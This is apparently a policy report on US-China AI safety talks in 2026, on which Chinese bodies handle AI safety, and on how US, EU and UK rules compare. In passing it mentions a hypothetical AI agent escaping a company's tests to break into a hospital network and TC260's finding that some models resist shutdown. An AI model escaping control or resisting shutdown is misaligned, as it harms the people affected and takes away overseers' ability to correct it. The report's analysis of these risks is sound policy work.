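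Xi and Trump met in Washington on 24 September. Xi said both countries had the ability and responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the almost identical commitments the two governments then published. Both governments said they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by the end of November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

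The American and Chinese accounts differed mainly in what they called the talks. The White House used "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the name does not limit the talks to future systems that surpass human intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, however, calls the talks the "AI Dialogue".

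At the same summit the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). These communications could help if a faulty AI system caused a military confrontation, but they are separate from the channel for AI incidents.

On 10 November Bessent spoke of "establishing a new dialogue with China on SI", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This appears to be the dialogue from September, but he gave new information about its content. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He did not announce any commitment to slow AI development.

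The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and repeated the phrase about human control. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

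BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, describing an agreement to establish such guardrails. Xinhua reports no such agreement, and Trump's remark does not identify any specific rule, so it is safer to read the talks as a general exchange of views. The same day, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He can hold both positions, but together they leave little room for the UN-centred rules that China says it wants.

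It is unclear whether the promised November exchange was anything more than this meeting. In September, IANS suggested that the date referred to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and neither Xinhua nor Reuters mentions a separate AI session there. The presidents talked for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and they also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss, which left too little time to compare methods for testing AI models.

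Xi and Trump also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. The three declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. Reuters' list of the declaration's main points does not include AI. The declaration would have been a natural place for Russia to join the 2024 commitment on human control, as Sun had proposed.

The table compares the Chinese and American accounts of the six meetings.

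| Meeting | Reported by both | Only in the Chinese account | Only in the American account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Discussion of AI risks | Objection to US restrictions on Chinese AI | Concern about misuse of AI by China |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | – | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold talks | Formal announcement of the dialogue | Focus on non-state actors; start within four to eight weeks |
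| New York, 20 September 2026 | Discussion of AI | Description as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism | AI as a main focus of the talks |
| Washington, 24 September 2026 | Dialogue, further exchange and incident channel | The name "AI Dialogue" | Agreement to say "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Discussion of AI | Xi's call for coordination and human control | Agreement that guardrails are good |

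### From diplomats to economic officials

The move to the trade consultations gave the Chinese delegation a much more senior leader, He Lifeng, a vice premier and Politburo member who runs the office of the Party's economic commission. An MFA department could report an American proposal to Beijing, but He Lifeng is better placed to get several ministries to act on it. He Lifeng also used to head NDRC, which coordinates AI policy, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now. Sheehan had therefore seen He Lifeng as Bessent's most logical counterpart.

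Existing economic contacts probably influenced the choice as much as knowledge of AI did. Sheehan notes that Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, reportedly helped Bessent set up the dialogue before the May summit, although the finance ministry has little to do with AI policy.

The New York talks may have involved less technical expertise than the Geneva talks. China's list for Geneva included CAC, MIIT and MOST, while published accounts of the New York talks name no technical body on either side. Specialists may still have attended or prepared papers. If they did not, their absence would have mattered little at an introductory session, but it would be a serious problem for an exchange on testing. He Lifeng and Bessent can agree that their governments will compare methods, but the officials who run chatbot registration, or who measured how often Chinese models produce working attack code,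 would have to make the comparison.

The ministry that speaks publicly about the talks has also changed. The MFA announced the agreement in May, but MOFCOM described the first session in September. MOFCOM also handles export controls and objects to American restrictions on Chinese AI, which makes it harder to keep discussion of AI safety separate from the dispute over technology.

Trade consultations are held regularly, so AI officials do not need a separate invitation each time. But officials at these meetings must divide their attention between AI and other subjects. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two governments might want to start with something easy. The two countries have extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027, but the talks could suffer if it breaks down.

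### Which Chinese body could discuss what

Bessent, Chinese scholars and Sheehan have proposed several subjects for the dialogue, and no single Chinese body has authority over all of them. The table draws on Sheehan's map of the bureaucracy, but the entries for incidents and military use are inferences from the bodies' existing duties.

| Subject | Competent Chinese bodies | Place in the talks so far |
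|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | CAC, with the standards committee TC260; MIIT's institute CAICT for technical methods | Bessent expects an exchange |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | CAC and the emergency team CNCERT for cyberattacks; the police and state security ministries; MOFCOM for model exports | Bessent's stated aim in May |
| Warnings about AI incidents | CNCERT for cyber incidents; unclear for others | Channel agreed in September |
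| Military use | The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces; the MFA's arms control department for negotiations | Nuclear statement in 2024 |
| Long-term direction of AI | MOST | No reported discussion |

Sheehan favours testing as a subject for the talks, particularly tests for threats that cross borders. He considers CAC the best partner for this because it already has a system of mandatory tests. But CAC has little experience of discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials, and its tests still deal mostly with content. Sheehan therefore thinks it could lead a working group, but not the whole delegation.

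The two governments share an interest in stopping terrorists from using AI to design biological weapons. Cyberattacks are harder to discuss because each government accuses the other of carrying them out. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* reports that when Trump raised the subject in May, Xi talked about American attacks on China. Limiting the discussion to criminals would avoid this argument, but investigators cannot always tell at first whether a criminal or a state is behind an attack.

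The incident channel is meant to help when a government might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, a risk that Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, has warned about. For example, an AI agent that a Chinese company is testing might escape and break into an American hospital's network. American investigators might then trace the attack to servers in China and suspect the Chinese state. A quick message from Beijing could explain what had happened and help the hospital stop the agent.

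For this to work, the company would have to notice the escape and tell its government, an official would need authority to pass the information on, and the Americans would have to believe it. A nuclear hotline is simpler in one respect, because governments control their own missiles, whereas an AI incident may begin inside a private company. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

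In ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read*, Michèle Flournoy, a Pentagon official under President Barack Obama, recalls that China had never been willing to discuss military hotlines or agreements on incidents at sea. China's acceptance of an AI channel is therefore a real change, but an agreement does not ensure that anyone will answer in a crisis.

### Pressure first or narrow cooperation

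McGuire argues that China will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith while it believes it can catch up with the United States. He estimates that China was eight months behind in spring 2026. He thinks Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get American technology and would regard any limit on its AI as arms control, which it has long distrusted. He also thinks the United States could not verify that China was complying.

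McGuire wants to tighten chip controls until the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then fear American models enough to want limits on both countries, and would be less likely to cheat because better American AI could detect it. He does not oppose talks in the meantime, but wants them to cover only safety and exclude export controls. He considers the nuclear commitment sensible but not a precedent for harder agreements, because those would restrict what China could develop.

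The Chinese scholars quoted in *AI Safety in China* are similarly doubtful about grand bargains. Xiao calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She recommends four narrower steps: exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises based on AI emergencies, work on shared terms, and communication about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. But Cai says China would not accept rules for assessing risk that the United States wrote alone.

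The Geneva talks support McGuire's description of Chinese priorities, since the MFA itself reported China's objection to American restrictions. The 2026 talks fit it less well. Greer said the leaders did not discuss chip controls in May. *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* (Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel in September although the United States announced no easing of export controls. China was evidently willing to talk about safety without an easing of chip controls in return.

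These agreements require little of China, however. Neither would stop a Chinese company from training or releasing a model, so they do not show how Beijing would respond to a proposal for real limits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, so the lack of limits does not prove Chinese bad faith.

There is better evidence for McGuire's claim that fear of American AI can change Chinese policy. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Beijing first dismissed Anthropic's Mythos model as hype, then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese networks remained exposed. Lee thinks this gave China a real incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. But a new model,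 rather than tighter chip controls, alarmed Beijing, and Lee expects China to speed up its own work on AI agents as well, which is close to the paradox Cai describes.

The United States kept up its pressure on China during the autumn, and the talks continued. In October it barred federal civilian agencies from using Chinese AI, and it tightened chip restrictions again shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, where Xi still asked for coordination on safety. Critics of the pressure may therefore overestimate how easily it would make China abandon talks. The pressure brought no visible concession, but a strategy that depends on widening a technological lead would need much more than two months to work.

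Two of Xiao's four proposals, on incidents and on safety evaluation, later appeared in the official plans. In January another Chinese scholar, Zhao Hai, had called at Davos for the government dialogue to resume. In February Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, had used the Munich Security Conference to urge cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. These unofficial contacts may have helped prepare the official talks. Similar ideas also came from the United States, where OpenAI called on governments in the week of the Washington summit to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats.

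For now, the case for narrow cooperation is stronger because it requires little trust. The two countries can compare methods for testing whether a model writes malware without verifying that the other is obeying a limit. McGuire's warning about mixing safety with export controls still applies, since the AI dialogue is part of trade consultations where either side can bring up chips. Sheehan suggests a working group on testing led by CAC, which would reduce this problem and bring back the missing expertise while leaving He Lifeng and Bessent in overall charge.

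## How the bodies compare with one another and with the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Chinese bodies give different accounts of AI safety. The table compares them on four questions. Where a body has not ranked the risks, the second column gives the risk its documents stress most.

| Body | Risk it puts first | Testing before release | Loss of control | Force of its documents |
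|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Political content | Companies test; CAC checks and approves public services | Not in the registration test; users should keep the final say over agents | Binding rules |
| TC260 | Political content in the chatbot test; no ranking in the framework | Writes the chatbot test | A present fault: some models resist shutdown | Voluntary unless a regulator relies on them |
| MIIT | Harm to dignity, health or public order | Ethics committees, mostly companies' own, review projects | Users must be able to intervene | Binding ethics measures with no penalties of their own; mostly voluntary standards |
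| CAICT | Serious harm from current systems | Tests models, mostly from volunteers | Medium to low priority | None |
| NDRC | Slow or disorderly development | No test of its own | No specific measure | Development plans; binding decisions on foreign investment |
| MOST | Unethical research | Experts re-examine some high-risk projects | Control as an ethical principle | Binding review measures of 2023; older principles are guidance |
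| MFA | Exclusion of countries from the technology | Supports testing by level of risk | Human control, without inspections | Diplomatic texts |
| MOFCOM | Misuse abroad, officially; leakage of technology, judging by its draft | None; exporters report the buyer and the deal | A stated aim, with no technical measure | Binding registration of exports; the AI list is a draft |
| MSS | Hostile foreign states | Wants stronger security reviews | Users should stop an agent that exceeds its authority | Warnings and articles |
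| CNCERT | Flaws that let attackers hijack software | None | Limit what an agent can reach | Alerts |
| CnAISDA | Catastrophic risks | Left to members | Early warning, with thresholds only in the English text | None |

Most of the bodies approach AI through a danger they already handle. CAC polices online speech, the MSS looks for spies and CNCERT deals with attacks on networks.

Only CAC combines a test with the power to keep a chatbot from the public. CAICT's tests for attack code come closer than CAC's to measuring a dangerous capability, but a company can ignore a bad result.

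TC260 and CAICT disagree most clearly about loss of control, but CAICT's ranking is ten months older than TC260's latest framework and may no longer reflect CAICT's view.

CnAISDA and TC260, the bodies that write most about extreme risks, cannot order companies to do anything. CAC can, but it has not yet made extreme risks part of registration.

### Three approaches in 2022 and what became of them

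Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, described three approaches to AI governance, each backed by a different part of the bureaucracy. CAC wrote rules for online algorithms, with a focus on public opinion. CAICT developed ways to test and certify "trustworthy" AI, and issued its first certificates, for facial recognition systems, in November 2021. MOST published ethics principles and encouraged companies to set up review committees.

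Sheehan thought CAC had the advantage because its approach was the most mature, suited the political mood and came from the most powerful of the three bodies, but he thought it would still need the other two. CAC had told companies to explain how their recommendation algorithms worked, and Sheehan expected the tools for judging those explanations to come from CAICT. He also expected many practical problems to surface first in the ethics committees that MOST was promoting.

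Sheehan's main prediction has been largely accurate. CAC has since led work on the binding rules for synthetic media, chatbots and AI companions. Sheehan was less accurate about where CAC would get its tools, at least for chatbots, because the registration test came from TC260 and CAICT's certificates are still voluntary.

Sheehan considered MOST's approach the lightest of the three and out of step with an increasingly hands-on government. The approach has lasted, and ethics committees have since become compulsory for sensitive research, but MIIT has taken over from MOST in running the system for AI.

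Sheehan also suggested watching whether MIIT's leaders would issue their own policy on trustworthy AI. The 2026 ethics measures come close to such a policy, since their criteria include control, transparency and traceability. Sheehan also suggested that rules for self-driving cars or medical AI might let MIIT take over the lead from an internet regulator. MIIT has not taken over the lead on AI services offered to the public.

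The three-way scheme no longer covers enough of the bodies that govern AI in China. Leaving out NDRC, MOFCOM and the MSS was reasonable in 2022, but NDRC now coordinates AI policy and MOFCOM may soon decide which models companies can export.

### Five documents and the tasks they assign

Researchers at CSET studied how responsibilities changed across five policy documents published between 2016 and 2024. After reviewing CSET's translations and earlier Carnegie research, they chose documents that differed in author, subject and date, but did not intend them as a complete set. They identified the actors each document named and the tasks it gave them.

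| Document | Author | Who receives which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| "Internet+" AI plan, 2016 | NDRC, MOST, MIIT and CAC | Nobody specific, apart from a brief reference to academia |
| New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | State Council | Nobody specific |
| "Trustworthy AI" white paper, 2021 | CAICT and a research arm of the online retailer JD | Companies make trustworthiness part of their culture; industry bodies evaluate products; insurers share the cost of accidents |
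| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | CAC and six other bodies | Government departments supervise services and develop rules; providers label images and videos, improve training data and counter illegal content |
| Draft AI law, 2024 | A group of scholars | Developers, providers and users assess and explain risks; companies respect workers' rights; "the State" creates new mechanisms |

CSET concludes that newer documents name more actors and give them more detailed responsibilities. Part of this trend may come from the choice of documents, because a regulation has to name the people who must obey it, while a national plan can leave that for later. Two of the three more specific texts, the white paper and the scholars' draft, also have no legal force.

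The ethics documents offer a fairer comparison because they deal with the same subject. Between 2019 and 2026, they moved from principles addressed to everyone to a procedure with named committees, deadlines and supervisors. This supports CSET's conclusion without relying on a comparison between a plan and a regulation.

The study provides less information about how ministries share power. The 2023 Measures list departments responsible for the internet, planning, education, science, industry, policing, broadcasting and publishing, and give them similar supervisory tasks. The scholars' draft often assigns work to "the State" without specifying which body. Chinese texts have become clearer about what a company must do than about which ministry has final authority.

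### Rivalry or division of labour

The two common explanations for this overlap are rivalry, in which ministries compete to get the leadership to adopt their own projects, and division of labour, in which each contributes its expertise to a shared policy. Sheehan found signs of both in 2022. He called Chinese ministries "notoriously competitive", but also noted that CAC's three-year plan for governing algorithms mentioned trustworthy algorithms and ethics committees, probably at the request of the other two camps.

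If the agencies are rivals, we would expect them to duplicate one another's work, take up new subjects before being assigned them, and resist a general law that would put another agency in charge. The competition to host a Chinese AI safety institute fits this prediction, as do the separate OpenClaw warnings, which gave differing advice.

If agencies divide the work, their rules should refer to one another and avoid duplicate checks. The ethics measures do this by exempting some services already under CAC's procedures from expert review. TC260's working group WG9, whose leaders come from several agencies, is another example of agencies working together.

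Published documents probably make the division of responsibilities look tidier than it is, because ministries sign a joint text only after settling their differences. Disputes are more likely to show up in private conversations and abandoned drafts, which outsiders seldom see. The evidence best fits a sequence in which agencies compete while a subject is new, then divide it once the leadership or NDRC has decided who does what. Agencies still seem to be competing over AI agents, since CAC, CAICT, TC260 and the MSS have all published their own advice or tests.

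A general AI law would be a good test of whether China's agencies divide the work of governing AI or compete for it. If they divide it, the law is likely to confirm each ministry's existing field. If they compete, the law is likely either to be delayed further or to expand one agency's powers and reduce those of others. Foreign governments need only find the right body for each subject if the work is divided, but if the agencies are rivals, an agreement with CAC could fail because MIIT or MOFCOM objected.

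### The United States: voluntary on paper

The United States also has no general AI law, and its federal government relies mainly on arrangements that are formally voluntary. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for frontier models, the most capable models of their time:

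- The company monitors a model's abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses them from outside.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump told reporters it was morally binding. In December the companies agreed to deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each must form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies must have minimum internal standards in place, and they "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. They set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

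China's nearest equivalent to the American accord is the AI Safety Commitments, which 17 companies endorsed in 2024. The accord is more demanding because it requires an outside auditor and now has deadlines. But the auditor will work for the company it assesses, much as a Chinese ethics committee usually belongs to the organisation whose projects it reviews.

An earlier executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with testing before release. It told agencies to create a classified benchmark for AI cyber capabilities. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, developers can ask whether a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the director of the National Security Agency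 (NSA), an intelligence service, makes the final decision on which models qualify.

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The legal forum Just Security argues that the president would in any case need to use an existing statute or ask Congress for a new one to impose a licence.

The administration has gone further than the order. According to the business news site PYMNTS, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models in June, before it had put the order into effect. It then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models could go ahead. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*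 argues that the framework is voluntary only in name.

The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still found it unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute depends on American companies for access to their models.

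China's chatbot rules similarly began as a duty to file and became an approval procedure. However, the Chinese testing standard is public, while the American benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished. Intelligence agencies also have a more visible role in the United States, where the NSA decides which American models need scrutiny and the director of national intelligence chairs the White House task force on AI. The MSS has no known part in approving Chinese chatbots.

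CAISI, the federal testing centre, works with companies by agreement. It is closer to CAICT than to CAC because it can find problems in a model but cannot keep the model off the market.

Three bills in Congress would change this by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The MONITOR Act would require approval, based on assessments by independent organisations, before an advanced model is released. The revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent assessors but would set no binding federal safety standards.

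The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. It would also allow CAISI to limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. No Chinese rule does either. But only one Republican backs the draft, and most of its provisions would not apply for 18 months.

California's law on frontier models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California does not approve models, but it can seek penalties of up to US$1 million for a violation. China leaves oversight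 of models used internally mostly to the companies themselves.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has a general AI law, the AI Act, while China does not. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, according to their capabilities. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. Providers of these models must also reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, report serious incidents and run evaluations that include adversarial tests.

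The European Commission's AI Office supervises these duties. They have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. Companies can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. But they get a legal presumption of compliance only by following formal European standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. The Commission had not yet asked for such standards for general-purpose models.

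The EU postponed other parts of the law in 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU delayed them partly because the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU gained time without fixing the law.

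China avoided this problem by working in smaller steps, and its chatbot test was in use before it became a national standard. The EU's approach is slower, but it gives companies a single law to follow and citizens a clearer basis for challenging those who break it.

The United Kingdom has no general AI law or approval procedure, so its AI Security Institute depends on developers' agreement to test leading models. Existing regulators apply the law on data protection, consumer rights and online safety. The UK has more specialised government testing than the EU but much less power to act on the results.

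### One model under five sets of rules

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a useful example because its American release is well documented. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would first offer the model only to trusted organisations vetted by the federal government. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, so the first row describes a hypothetical application to do so, made by OpenAI or by a Chinese company with an equally capable model.

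| Jurisdiction | Before public release | After release | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Tests for 31 risks, a signed report and approval from provincial and national authorities; possibly ethics review | Labels, monitoring, removal of illegal content, retesting after important updates | Yes, before and after |
| US federal government | Up to 30 days' access if the NSA classes it as a covered model; voluntary on paper | Audits and board reports under the accord | No general power, but export controls and pressure have restricted releases |
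| California | Published safety framework and a report on the model | Reports of critical safety incidents | No approval power; penalties |
| European Union | Evaluation, reduction of systemic risks, documentation and notice to the Commission | Incident reports and continued risk management | No prior approval; the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model |
| United Kingdom | No general duty; testing by agreement | Existing law on data, consumers and online safety | No general power over AI models |

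The authorities would also look for different faults. Suppose GPT-5.6 could write code that broke into hospital networks. The NSA's benchmark targets that ability, the EU requires the provider to assess it, and the British institute might discover it. China's registration test might miss it because the test does not cover cyberattacks.

If the model were harmless in that respect but gave a frank account of Taiwan's politics, only the Chinese authorities would have grounds to refuse it.

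In a third case, a police force uses the model to predict which residents are likely to commit crimes, based only on their personal profiles. EU law forbids this use, even if the model has passed every evaluation. Chatbot registration would not cover it, because the police would not be offering a service to the public.

### Where the lists of risks agree and where they part

Official lists of AI risks now share several entries. TC260's framework, the White House accord, California's law and the EU's Code of Practice all cover cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The TC260, California and EU documents also list loss of control, which the accord addresses less directly, through checks on a model's alignment and on unintended hacking.

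Both China and the United States also worry about attacks on critical infrastructure. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that Chinese documents identify finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport as exposed to frontier AI (*China and the US are competing for AI dominance*, Associated Press report on ABC News, 2026).

However, the US and Chinese governments each see the other as part of the danger. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Washington accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract capabilities from American models, while Beijing accuses the United States of trying to monopolise the industry. Such accusations also appear in Chinese safety documents, where TC260 and the MSS both list export controls among AI's risks.

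The deepest differences concern political speech and the power of the state. China is the only one of the four governments that requires a chatbot to give approved political answers before it can open to the public. The United States has a much narrower political test. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". Companies may still sell other models to everyone else.

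The EU differs from the other three on surveillance because its AI Act limits some of what governments can do to their own citizens. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by mass scraping, and real-time biometric identification by police in public places. The ban on police use has exceptions, and the Act does not cover military or national security uses. The American accord is about dangerous capabilities, and the British institute also concentrates on security.

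Chinese rules protect individuals against discrimination and breaches of privacy, but they mainly restrain companies. China's binding AI rules, unlike the EU's, do not list forbidden state uses, although the draft law by Nanjing University scholars would ban large-scale unlawful surveillance.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project makes the strongest case that China and its foreign partners mean different things by "safety". Colville examined sample questions that were marketed as a supplement to the registration standard and partly written by a body that played a key role in drafting the standard. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". In these questions, academic research or public art can also count as terrorism or extremism.

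Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Those from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised government policy instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. Three chatbots and one question are too few to measure how common such answers are, but the answers match what the standard requires.

Colville argues that the problem goes beyond censorship, because a test meant to make chatbots safe may increase a risk that some AI safety researchers consider catastrophic, namely that AI could help authoritarian governments control information. Colville also found that ten of the 17 companies that signed the 2024 safety commitments had helped draft the standard. This makes it harder to assume that by "safety" the companies meant only protection from dangers such as weapons or loss of control.

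Colville was answering people who saw Chinese and foreign views converging, including Sheehan, Singer and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. In ABC News, Sun makes a related case for cooperation. He says China is paying more attention to loss of control, malicious use, cyber threats and AI agents, and that it would be a mistake to dismiss the whole safety debate as geopolitical competition.

TC260's concern about AI resisting shutdown and CAICT's malware tests support Sun on this point, because neither danger depends on a country's political system. Colville also thinks dialogue on catastrophic risks is worthwhile.

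However, Sun's reply does not resolve Colville's main objection, because political content is still part of the test a chatbot must pass before it reaches the Chinese public. That test can also make a model less truthful. When Colville asked Zhipu's model about democratisation in Taiwan, which has held direct presidential elections since 1996, its output included the claim that "there is no such thing as a 'democratization process' in Taiwan". Because Zhipu publishes the model's weights, users outside China can get the same answer.
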